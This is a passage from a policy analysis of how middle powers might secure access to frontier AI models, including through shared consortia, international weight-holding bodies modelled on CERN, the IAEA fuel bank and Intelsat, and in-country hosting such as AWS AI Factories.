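The strongest objection to Leicht is that no promise can bind a volatile president. Axios recounts that in about a month, Donald Trump delayed an order on AI releases, signed a weaker one that ruled out mandatory licensing, and then put Anthropic's models under export controls. Leicht cites the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States as the closest thing to what he wants, but notes that it has stalled.

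An agreement with a developer has the same problem, because the developer must obey its own government. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a president's promise, but it would almost certainly allow exceptions for national security. Still, much of the danger comes from haste rather than hostility. An official about to cut off the whole world might stop to exempt hospitals in 20 countries if a signed agreement named them and a published procedure required a check. A promise could prevent that kind of accident with fairly little effort. If a president meant to cut an ally off, the ally would have only what it already controlled, such as a licensed copy, a released escrow key or a weaker model on its own machines.

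## Could a group of middle powers build and hold a model in common?

Middle powers that don't want to rely on an American promise could train a model together and keep the weights themselves. The US government could not switch off the model, because no American company would run it. Supporters usually compare the idea to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

### Where the comparison with CERN fails

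Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in the early 1950s, when none of them could afford a large particle accelerator alone. Each member pays according to its national income and has one vote in the governing council. These contributions fund machines on the Franco-Swiss border that physicists from all over the world use. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

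Like a particle accelerator, a frontier model costs more than most states can afford alone, but a group could share the cost. The model is harder to guard. CERN can welcome thousands of visiting scientists because nobody can steal its 27-kilometre accelerator, and its discoveries lose no value when other laboratories read about them. A visitor could copy a model's files, and the model may be dangerous in the wrong hands.

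CERN also has no rival that could make its machine obsolete within months. Its main accelerator started up in 2008, whereas AI chips last about four years on average, according to the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*. A shared AI laboratory would have to keep asking its members for money to replace its equipment.

People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different projects. In the Future of Life Institute's *iaea and cern for ai* (2024), it means one facility that trains all frontier models, under an international inspectorate. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses it to mean bringing together developers now kept apart by law or distrust between countries. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, meant a research council that would pool Europe's resources. Only some of these projects would give member states a secret model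 to share.

### Three plans

The most detailed plan, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), proposes that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years on an institute for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The institute would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips, and install them on one to five campuses.

The follow-up by the International Center for Future Generations in early 2025 explains who would hold the weights. The proposed institute would publish its models as long as that was safe. It would license more dangerous ones to approved companies, which would receive the weights and serve customers. It would keep the most dangerous models to itself and run them for users, which is full hosted access. Licensing looks like the weak point, because several private companies would hold copies of a model that the institute considered too risky to publish.

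The plan has two security tiers, with most research at RAND's SL1 or SL2 and sensitive models at SL3 or SL4. Governments that wanted access to the sensitive research would themselves have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. If that rule also applied to using the models, it could exclude the states that most need a host.

The second plan leaves more undecided. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for countries that have serious AI talent and resources but cannot sustain frontier development alone. It assumes for illustration that the partnership would license its models, but leaves the founders to choose licensing, central hosting, open release or a mixture.

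They also make a good argument for shared ownership. A single state can restrict access to a model whenever it wants, but partners with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold it from everyone. Shared ownership gives less protection to a single member that has fallen out with the rest.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the American cut-off in June 2026, sets out the third and most expensive plan. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to match the American frontier would take about $500 billion over four years, 3 million advanced chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. He writes that some readers will take this as a plan and others as proof that it could never work. He expects governments to refuse and still prefers negotiated access to American models, but he thinks a project on this scale might become necessary if American policy gets more erratic.

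| | European institute | Bridge-power partnership | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and neighbouring EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Willing countries with strong AI resources, outside the United States and China | The EU, Canada and Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea if they wish |
| Who decides | National representatives on strategy; managers on daily business | Managers with wide freedom, under member states' oversight | A company's founders, with a senior "czar" from each government as go-between |
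| Who holds the weights | Anyone, licensed companies or the institute, depending on the danger | For the founders to decide | The company, which the members would own |
| Members' access | Full members can use the most sensitive models; partial members cannot | Guaranteed and cheap, possibly in proportion to contributions | Member governments first; outside funders get guaranteed access one rung lower |
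| Security | SL1–2 for open research, SL3–4 for sensitive work | No detailed plan | "Somewhat secure" data centres, with help from members' security agencies |

None of the plans aims for SL5 from the start, although the paper by Juijn and colleagues allows for it later. A successful project would therefore begin with a model that the most capable states could probably steal.

### Why the budgets differ more than tenfold

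The two plans with itemised budgets differ in almost every line.

| Item | European institute, three years | Moonshot, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networks and buildings | €24.5 billion | $275–300 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| Energy and other running costs | €2.5 billion | $13 billion, including new power supply |
| Renting chips until the data centres open | None | $25 billion |
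| Buying existing AI companies | None | $25 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | None | $3 billion |
| Payments to voters, regions and industries | None | $80 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | About $500 billion |

Most of the difference comes from the number of chips. The institute's superchips contain 400,000 AI chips, and Leicht wants 7.5 times as many. He also expects each chip, including its share of the building, to cost roughly a third more, because the buyer would be inexperienced and the market crowded.

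Pay accounts for much of the rest. Both plans assume about 3,000 staff. Juijn and colleagues budget €500,000 per person per year, while Leicht's figure works out at more than $5 million because he wants to hire people who already work at the leading American developers. The project would have to match their salaries and compensate them for the shares they would give up.

The plans also have different targets. Juijn and colleagues calculated in 2024 what it would take to have competitive computing power by 2026. They hoped to "topple the game board" with 3 to 10 research programmes on neglected approaches, rather than beat American companies using the method those companies already use. Leicht calls new approaches long shots and argues that a developer with far more chips will probably be the first to find one that works. He therefore budgets for the only method known to produce frontier models.

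A government that wants a dependable service should prefer Leicht's reasoning. The International Center for Future Generations would be satisfied if only about a tenth of the institute's programmes met their goals. A research agency can sensibly accept that rate, but a ministry can't plan its cyber defence around a one-in-ten chance of getting a model.

Abecassis and colleagues give estimates that fall between the two. They project that one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the chip cluster for it $20.6 billion. The first figure excludes staff pay, and neither is an annual budget. They warn that the estimates are unreliable and note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion as early as 2026, while their own projection for that year is $1.1 billion.

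Prices since then support the higher figures. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster from xAI, another American developer. Less than three years of that rent would use up the European institute's budget. Leicht admits his numbers could be off by a lot, but hundreds of billions now looks more realistic than tens.

### Training one model at several sites

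All three plans allow for several sites, because few places in Europe could supply several gigawatts to one building and few governments would pay for a data centre in another country. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines *distributed training* as training one model across computing sites that are far apart, with one organisation coordinating them.

In the simplest method, every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After a while the sites send one another their changes to the weights, average them, and continue from the same new version.

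Exchanging model changes between sites used to be the obstacle. Suppose a model takes up 2.8 terabytes, one round of training takes 10 seconds, and the line between sites carries 50 gigabytes a second. Sending a full set of changes then takes 56 seconds. If the sites exchange changes after every round, their chips are idle most of the time. If they exchange changes every 500 rounds, the chips are idle for 56 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of work, or about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers have found ways to train with such long gaps between exchanges with little loss of quality, at least for the models they have tried.

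*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, RAND, 2026) found that spreading compute across medium-sized sites in several countries could make it substantially easier for Europe to get the electricity it needs. Grid companies are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one enormous one, and the sites can wait in different countries' connection queues at the same time. The politics also get easier, because more governments can host a data centre and countries outside the EU can join more easily.

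With distributed training, Europe could use scattered chips for one large training run when no single cluster is big enough, but this does not add any chips. At the beginning of 2026, Europe's working AI chips were equivalent to about 123,000 of Nvidia's older H100, while the United States had about 1.4 million. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to reach around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. The RAND study is not a fully independent check on the bridge-power plan, because Negele co-wrote both, but the study's finding about chips makes the plan look harder to carry out.

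### What several sites do to security

When every site has a complete copy, a thief needs to break into only one. At the illustrative 2 per cent yearly risk per site used in earlier sections, the chance that at least one of five campuses is breached would be nearly 10 per cent a year.

The project could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that a thief at one site would get only a fragment. The sites would then have to communicate constantly, which slows training over long distances. The operators would also regularly save complete backups so that a fault did not destroy months of work, and someone would have to guard those backups.

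Training also rules out a tight cap on outgoing data, which is one of the best defences for a site that only runs the model to answer questions. In the example above, each training site sends out 2.8 terabytes every 84 minutes, or about 550 megabytes a second. A stolen copy of the model would be no larger than one of these routine transfers. The guards would have to control where the data goes, using encrypted private lines between fixed sites and equipment that blocks transfers to any other destination.

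Abecassis and colleagues mention Franco-British work on federated learning, in which national computing centres train a model together while each keeps its own data. This helps a country that won't let its medical records leave its territory, but it does not protect the weights if every centre still receives the model.

Members could reduce the risk by training at several sites and running the finished model at only one or two. The other sites would erase their copies under inspection when training ended. Inspectors could confirm that a site had wiped its machines, but they could not rule out that someone had made another copy earlier.

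### Would the members have enough chips?

For now, a group of middle powers would not have enough computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. If one of the newer chips is as powerful as two H100s, a cautious assumption, the European institute would need the equivalent of 800,000 H100s, more than six times what Europe had at the start of 2026. Leicht's project would need 6 million, nearly twice what RAND expects Europe to have for all purposes in 2030.

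Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever design can replace some of the chips. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht answers that the low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run. They exclude earlier experiments and the chips that run a developer's own AI agents, which now do much of the work in a leading laboratory.

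Until the project had a good model of its own, the agents writing its code would have to run on American models, so the project would begin with the same dependence it was meant to end. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building competing ones.

The bridge-power plan is also too optimistic about staff. It states that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes Europeans and Canadians who have spent their careers in California. They might return home for enough money and a leader they respect, but the figure doesn't show that they would.

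The members could still buy the chips, since European and Canadian governments together can borrow far more than $500 billion. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele put a lack of capital first among the reasons Europe has fallen behind. But money would be enough only if the United States allowed the sale.

### American pressure on the supply of chips

Almost all the chips would come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government could stop the sales with an export rule. Leicht expects it to consider doing so, since a government that restricts frontier models has an obvious reason to restrict the chips needed to make them.

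His answer is what he calls a coercion shield. If Washington blocked chip sales to the coalition, its members would withhold things that American chipmaking needs, such as ASML's lithography machines. The threat would be aimed partly at Nvidia, which would lose a large customer and its own supplies, and might lobby the White House to back down. The members would ask only that chip sales continue.

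Such a threat would work too slowly to restore access to a hosted model. But a blocked chip order also takes months to do damage, so the threat could still work in time.

Even so, the likely members control few of the strongest sources of leverage. Leicht, like Belfield, doubts that East Asian allies would risk their American protection, including South Korea, which makes much of the world's advanced memory. ASML's most advanced machines depend on light sources made in California, which gives Washington influence over them too. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has only limited leverage in the supply chain for AI. The shield might deter an American government that doubted the project would succeed, but it would be less likely to work once the project was close to success and intelligence agencies had begun to worry.

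### Members that leave

The United States could also draw members away one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large American data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that a British government would refuse. If an important member left, the others would have to cover its share of the cost and might lose a site.

He suggests that members pay most of their contribution early, or receive shares in the company that they forfeit if they leave. Suppose a country promises $40 billion in four equal yearly payments. If it leaves after one year, it forfeits $10 billion and saves $30 billion. If it leaves after three, it forfeits $30 billion and saves $10 billion. Forfeiture alone therefore does least to deter members from leaving at the beginning, when an American offer could do most to stop the project. Early payment fixes this, but parliaments would have to hand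 over the money before seeing any results. Neither method will keep members in if they come to believe that the model will fail, since the shares will then be worth little.

CERN's members originally committed for at least seven years. The International Center for Future Generations recommends long commitments for the AI institute too, along with rules for suspending or expelling a member that passes technology to outsiders or deliberately obstructs the work.

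Expulsion would achieve little against a member with a licensed copy or a training site, which may still have the whole model.

Central hosting solves that problem but makes every member depend on the host country. If the only copy ran in France, Canada would depend on France much as it now depends on the United States. With two hosts in different member states, neither could cut off the rest. In the running example, the second site would raise the yearly risk of a leak from 2 to about 4 per cent, which seems worth accepting for a group formed to escape dependence.

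### Slow decisions

A project with 30 governments on its board could take months to make a decision that a company makes in an afternoon. All three plans would keep governments out of daily operations to avoid such delays. The International Center for Future Generations would set up the institute as a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law already provides for. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed, far faster than a new treaty organisation could.

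EuroHPC also shows that such bodies can struggle to recruit. In their report on 2023, EU auditors found that it had recruited only 21 more people and had 36 staff in all. EuroHPC attributed the slow recruitment to its small administrative team and the difficulty of finding specialists. A frontier laboratory would need almost a hundred times as many staff.

Governments can delegate hiring and engineering, but they will want to decide whether to release a dangerous model or suspend a member's access. The center proposes settling some of these decisions in advance. For example, once a model passed a set test of its ability to help with cyberattacks, stricter rules would apply without a new negotiation. This is the best available answer, because a board that needs a large majority for every emergency may not reach one in time. However, it works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw, and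 the June order shows how unexpected an emergency can be.

### Staff from many countries

The more states take part, the more staff an intelligence service can try to recruit or plant. Juijn and colleagues propose occasional integrity tests, a programme to detect disloyal employees, and strict rules on who may access the model weights. The follow-up plan would keep sensitive work in closed in-house teams and let outside partners join only the open research.

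Vetting would be uneven because each member would vet its own citizens, whom its security service knows best. The security of the whole project would then depend on the least thorough service. NATO accepts this problem and relies on clearances that each member grants to its own people. With a shared model, limiting how many people can access the weights matters more than what nationality they are.

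Leicht's recruitment plan makes secrecy even harder. He wants to recruit thousands of people from American laboratories, partly because they would bring techniques with them, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Rivals could then hire the same people away. Losing this know-how is less serious than losing the weights, but it would shorten any lead the members had paid for.

Members might also spy on their own project. A government that fears expulsion, or a quarrel with the host country, has reason to want its own copy of the model as insurance. A consortium's security plans therefore have to treat members' intelligence services as possible thieves, which is difficult when those services also help guard the site.

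### Is a weaker shared model worth having?

Leicht argues against building a cheaper model that trails the frontier. He writes that such a model will not meet its owners' needs if the United States withholds access to frontier models. If access stays open, they would do better to buy American models and spend the money elsewhere.

The June cut-off was short and left older models running, so it falls between those two cases. If a longer interruption also took away older American models, a weaker shared model would serve as a backup for hospitals and tax offices, though not for cyber defenders. Leicht himself accepts that a model somewhat behind the frontier gives secure access where the best performance isn't needed and slightly reduces American leverage.

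Such a reserve would be far cheaper and easier to guard than a frontier model, and less damaging to lose. The members would have to be honest with their voters that it would not make them equal to the United States.

### What Europe had funded by December 2026

European governments have so far paid for research and for the inputs to a shared model. An early effort, ALT-EDIC, brought together 16 EU states to train models in their own languages. Juijn and colleagues put its budget at less than €100 million, which they considered far too little to produce a competitive general-purpose model.

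The EU's largest relevant plan is for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the EU did not invite bids for the seven sites until July 2026, so the 2027 date now looks unlikely. Seven sites of that size would have more chips than the European institute needs, but one project could use them only if other customers gave up capacity.

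*Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries launched a joint programme for industrial AI in September and intend to put more than €10 billion into it. *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a November *Financial Times* report that Brussels was considering a €50 billion fund to invest in technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Even if the EU created this fund and spent all of it on one model, the money would cover little more than a tenth of Leicht's budget.

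Seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing to a European CERN for AI, in Paris on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory with publicly funded computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

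Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote from a French news report, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than 3 per cent of what the European institute would need and about 0.4 per cent of what Leicht proposes. The same article describes an open laboratory that will study new designs, such as models of the physical world. EFAI's members will be able to share most of what it finds, which makes it more like the real CERN than any of the three plans, but it does not give them a frontier model to run for one another.

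## Could an international body hold frontier weights for its members?

A regional laboratory would leave out most of the world's states, including those with the least influence in Washington or Brussels. An international body could in principle serve them all. Researchers have published several designs for such a body since 2023, but nobody has built one. The closest working precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's store of low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel in eastern Kazakhstan.

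### Four designs for a global host

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes the least disruptive design, a partnership of governments and companies called the Frontier AI Collaborative. Private developers would continue training models as before. The Collaborative would buy access to existing models or pay for new ones, then distribute them to countries that commercial developers serve badly. It would restrict the movement of any weights it held and might exclude states likely to use the models for non-peaceful purposes. Ho and colleagues do not settle who would decide on releases, and they doubt that access alone would do much for poor countries, which would also need education, infrastructure and local firms to benefit.

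In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a body that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train advanced models. Its members would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, by Belfield's figures. MAGIC would work in a single guarded facility in a neutral country such as Singapore.

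In its first years, MAGIC would mainly do research rather than host models for its members to use. Its most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, a rule that *Taking control* (2023) repeats in a later account of the plan. Ministries therefore could not query models on those computers remotely. Members would at first receive finished scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share. They could use general-purpose models only later, if the consortium judged them safe.

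Brundage, who also co-wrote the Collaborative proposal, wants companies and countries to merge their frontier work gradually into one civilian project. The project would reach SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, before pooling its work on capabilities. By then, nobody should be able to remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Users around the world would get limited remote access to the best model and freer access to weaker ones. The project could also place weaker models in secure data centres abroad, or publish them.

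The fourth design borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the design as work in progress, with many details likely to be wrong. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the new organisation: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more existing developers to train its models.

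| Design | Who may train | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Access for states that do not build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Anyone; the body may fund models of its own | The developer or the Collaborative | Not settled | Affordable access, with help to use it |
| MAGIC | Only the consortium, above a computing limit | The consortium, in an isolated facility | The consortium, after safety checks | Scientific results first, general models later |
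| Brundage's single project | Existing developers at first, then increasingly the project | The project, in SL5 data centres | Members, with wider approval for riskier decisions | Remote access in tiers; some weaker models released |
| Intelsat for AGI | Contractors; others only below 10²⁷ operations or with approval | Nine founders, each with an encrypted part | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Cheap, restricted remote access for states that accept the training limit |

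The Collaborative gives user states another supplier, while MAGIC and the Intelsat plan would eliminate competing suppliers. A ministry that the Collaborative turned away could still go to a company. Under the Intelsat plan, a country that broke the training limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members, because Forethought intends access to be used for enforcement.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

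Ho and colleagues name the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank as a model for the Collaborative. The bank addresses a similar fear. Many countries run nuclear reactors but cannot enrich uranium, so a supplier could shut down their power stations for political reasons. They could build their own enrichment plants, but these can also make material for bombs. A guaranteed fuel reserve gives countries less reason to build them.

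The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, in the form used to make fuel for the most common type of reactor. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years. Jawerth writes in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that it is enough for one full load of a large reactor, or three regular refuellings. The agency owns the uranium, and a Kazakh company stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen.

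The money came from voluntary contributions. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett promised $50 million if the agency raised another $100 million, according to Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium*. The United States gave $50 million, the European Union $32 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The pledges cover the estimated running costs until 2036.

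A state must meet several conditions to buy from the bank:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply, and it cannot get fuel on the market or in any other way.
- It has a full inspection agreement with the agency, and the agency's board is not considering any problem with how the state is carrying it out.
- It pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the fuel leaves.
- It uses the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

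The agency's board approved the scheme in 2010, and the director general can act on a request without a new vote. This is the feature most worth copying for AI, because a state in trouble does not have to persuade other governments during the crisis.

By August 2024 no state had asked the IAEA's fuel bank for fuel, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). Before the bank opened in 2017, VOA, the American public broadcaster, reported that it might never have a customer and that this would be the best outcome. The reserve may still reassure buyers or discourage suppliers from cutting them off, but nobody has tested whether it would deliver fuel under political pressure.

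Delivery would depend on other countries. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China. The first shipment, from France, took more than four weeks to arrive by truck, ship and train. Part of the stock was Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched.

The bank was also slow to set up. The Arms Control Association (2015) traces the idea to a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower, and the bank did not store its first uranium until 13 years after Buffett's promise.

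### Why a model is harder to bank than uranium

The uranium in the fuel bank is as useful as it was in 2019, although its cylinders need new certificates from time to time. A model bank stocked that year might have held OpenAI's GPT-2, which took about a ten-thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-4. The bank would need a new model every few months to stay near the frontier, and each deposit would need a willing developer and a government that allowed it.

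A reactor operator also controls the fuel once it arrives. The supplier can refuse the next delivery but cannot stop the reactor, so the buyer has a year or more to find another source. The user of a hosted model has no such reserve, because the host can stop the service immediately.

The agency could buy its uranium by open tender because several companies make the same product. Very few companies make frontier models, and none sells the weights. But weights, unlike fuel, are not used up when they are supplied, so one set can serve any number of states if there are enough chips. Computing power would be the scarce resource in a model bank, so the equivalent of the 90 tonnes would be a block of chips kept free for emergencies.

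A modest version of the idea could still work. An international body could hold a model one generation behind the frontier and run it only for states that had lost commercial access through no fault of their own, under criteria agreed in advance. Like the uranium bank, it would stay out of the ordinary market, so developers would have less reason to object. It would hardly have been needed in June 2026, when the older American models kept running, but it could keep essential public services going in a longer and wider cut-off.

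### What Intelsat gave its smaller members

Intelsat ran an advanced technology for other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which could have built a satellite network alone, chose in 1962 to build one with others and signed the first agreements in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

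Intelsat's members received service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. They could also own the ground stations on their territory. Its rules against price discrimination meant that when competition forced prices down in rich countries, developing countries paid less too.

The voting rules gave the United States control with some limits. It began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 points from other members, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members did not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement on matters such as budgets and launches fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice most decisions were unanimous. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

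The first agreements were quick partly because Washington kept the negotiations small. Within a month of the 1962 law, it had decided to leave out the UN and developing countries, fearing Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for an American-led club that later admits others than for a host that both superpowers share.

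### One site and the country around it

A global host would be an even more tempting target than a regional one. If it were the only supplier, successful sabotage would cut off service for everyone at once.

To prevent leaks, Hausenloy and colleagues propose strict background checks, monitoring of scientists' private lives, and prison for leakers. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that secrets can be kept. The project stayed hidden from the public, but Soviet agents inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb to Moscow. MAGIC would find secrecy harder to maintain because it would recruit from rival states. As a fallback, Hausenloy and colleagues accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would protect against sabotage but give thieves more targets.

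Brundage would have outside experts, possibly including the US National Security Agency (NSA), regularly test the defences by attacking them. He admits that governments' involvement could turn the project into an arm of a national security state, or make it look like one. If the NSA took part, other members would have to accept that an American agency knew the weaknesses of their shared host.

Hosting the models in a neutral country would still leave problems with power, chips and the host's control over the site. Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, while Singapore's peak demand is about 8. A site that only ran finished models could be smaller, but it would still need advanced chips, for which Singapore now depends on American export licences. The host country could also cut the power or send in the police. A treaty could forbid this, as CERN's does by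 giving the laboratory legal immunities, but the host would still be physically able to do it.

Forethought prefers spreading the data centres among the founders, with half the computing in the United States. Each founder would receive an encrypted part of the weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This protects a stored copy well, but a model has to be in a usable form on some machine to answer questions. The founders' leaders would therefore also have access to switches that disable the data centres if the United States tried to seize them. If any one founder could use the switch alone, nine governments instead of one could cut off a user state's service.

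### Deadlock and domination

Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that CERN's council decides by simple majority, with one vote per member. This stops one state from dominating, and the members were able to suspend Russia's observer status within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The suspension shows that an international host can exclude a country too. The United States seems unlikely to put its best models under a council where it would have one vote among dozens.

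Weighted votes would make the United States more likely to join, but would make membership less valuable to other countries. In the Intelsat plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or declaring that a country has broken the rules, need a two-thirds majority.

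That limit is weaker than it looks because companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would make up 67.5 per cent of those, just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the rule that six of the nine founders must also agree, but the draft treaty attached to the plan omits it. The other founders would need to restore it before signing.

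With that rule in place, the plan would give user states more protection than they have now. In June 2026 one department in Washington could end access worldwide by sending a letter. Under the plan, at least five other founders would have to support ending a country's access. However, the United States could still use its own laws against the American companies that trained the models.

Member states might also vote in bad faith. Brundage points out that a country with a secret project could use its vote to slow the shared one while it caught up. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen by lot, who would have no such interest. That might work for questions such as how much risk is acceptable, but governments would probably not let a random panel decide who gets a model that can break into their networks.

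Critics also fear that one body with a monopoly on the most powerful AI could dominate everyone, whatever its founding treaty said. Forethought lists this among its own main hesitations, but replies that a purely American government project would concentrate power more, since the partners in an international project would fear domination and demand checks. Brundage argues that the models can be kept in one place without giving one group control, and compares the project to an electricity monopoly that the law obliges to serve everyone. Unlike an electricity company, however, a world AI monopoly would have no authority above it. The Collaborative largely avoids this problem because it would have competitors.

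### Would the United States and China hand over their weights?

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, and it was never adopted. Brundage accepts that his project resembles the plan and might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences. Companies developed frontier AI, so it did not begin as a military weapon. The machines for making advanced chips also come from very few suppliers, so a determined group could restrict who builds a rival. The first difference has shrunk since he wrote, because the US government now controls who may use some models.

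He would start small. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, and once a second had matched it, the first would raise its share to 3 per cent. Each promise could be made conditional on enough others joining, so that no company had to move first alone. This approach suits computing power, which a company can withdraw later, but not weights, which it can't take back once it has shared them.

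Forethought expects the United States to join because other members would share the costs and provide talent and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets, though Forethought concedes that many such threats look unlikely today and would become credible mainly if leaders believed AGI was close. Another obstacle is that the United States may have less need for partners than it did with Intelsat, when it needed other countries' consent to build ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. An American AI developer can serve foreign customers over the existing internet, without a new organisation.

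China might find the transfer of weights easier to accept than the voting, since its developers already publish many of their weights. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make joining more acceptable to China. China would still be buying shares in an organisation with an American majority, so a body that holds the best weights of both countries is very unlikely in the next few years. The Collaborative would require much less, because it could rent access while the developers kept their weights, but its members would then depend on the developers' governments much as they do now.

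### What the UN and China have offered

The UN's AI institutions do not host models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern AI. A year earlier, a UN advisory body recommended a fund to give poorer countries shared computing power for training and adapting models. The fund could help a university tune a downloadable model to a local language, but it would not supply frontier weights.

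China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Its stated purposes were to coordinate rules and development plans and to help developing countries share in the technology. The proposal did not include a shared facility for frontier weights. If the organisation later ran Chinese models for its members from Shanghai, those members would depend on the Chinese government as other states now depend on the US government.

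Forethought considers a UN-led project more legitimate than its own plan and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. The UN has so far chosen an easier task, a scientific panel that closely resembles the Commission on Frontier AI, another of the bodies that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023. That commission would build agreement among experts and would not need to hold any weights.

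## Can a developer run its model inside the user's country?

A government with a suitable building can already have an American company run a leading model inside it, although no international body holds frontier weights. Google has offered this with its Gemini models since August 2025. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, followed with Anthropic's Claude on 2 December 2026. In both cases the company keeps control of the weights, and the government's questions and the model's answers can stay in the country.

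### Claude inside an AWS AI Factory

An AWS AI Factory is a computing site that AWS builds for one customer, or for a group the customer chooses. The customer provides the data centre, electricity and cooling. AWS supplies the chips, storage and networking, and only its own staff may operate them. Installation takes roughly three to six months once the building is ready. AWS negotiates a separate price for each site.

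When a ministry's software sends Claude a question, chips in the ministry's own building produce the answer. The weights must therefore be in the building too, at least while the model runs. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) promises that Anthropic has no access to the questions and answers, and that the hardware keeps AWS's staff out too. AWS says that NCC Group, an outside security firm, has validated the design of Nitro, the hardware system behind this promise. Cornelißen's *Claude on-premises* (2026) found no independent check of the protection in the new service.

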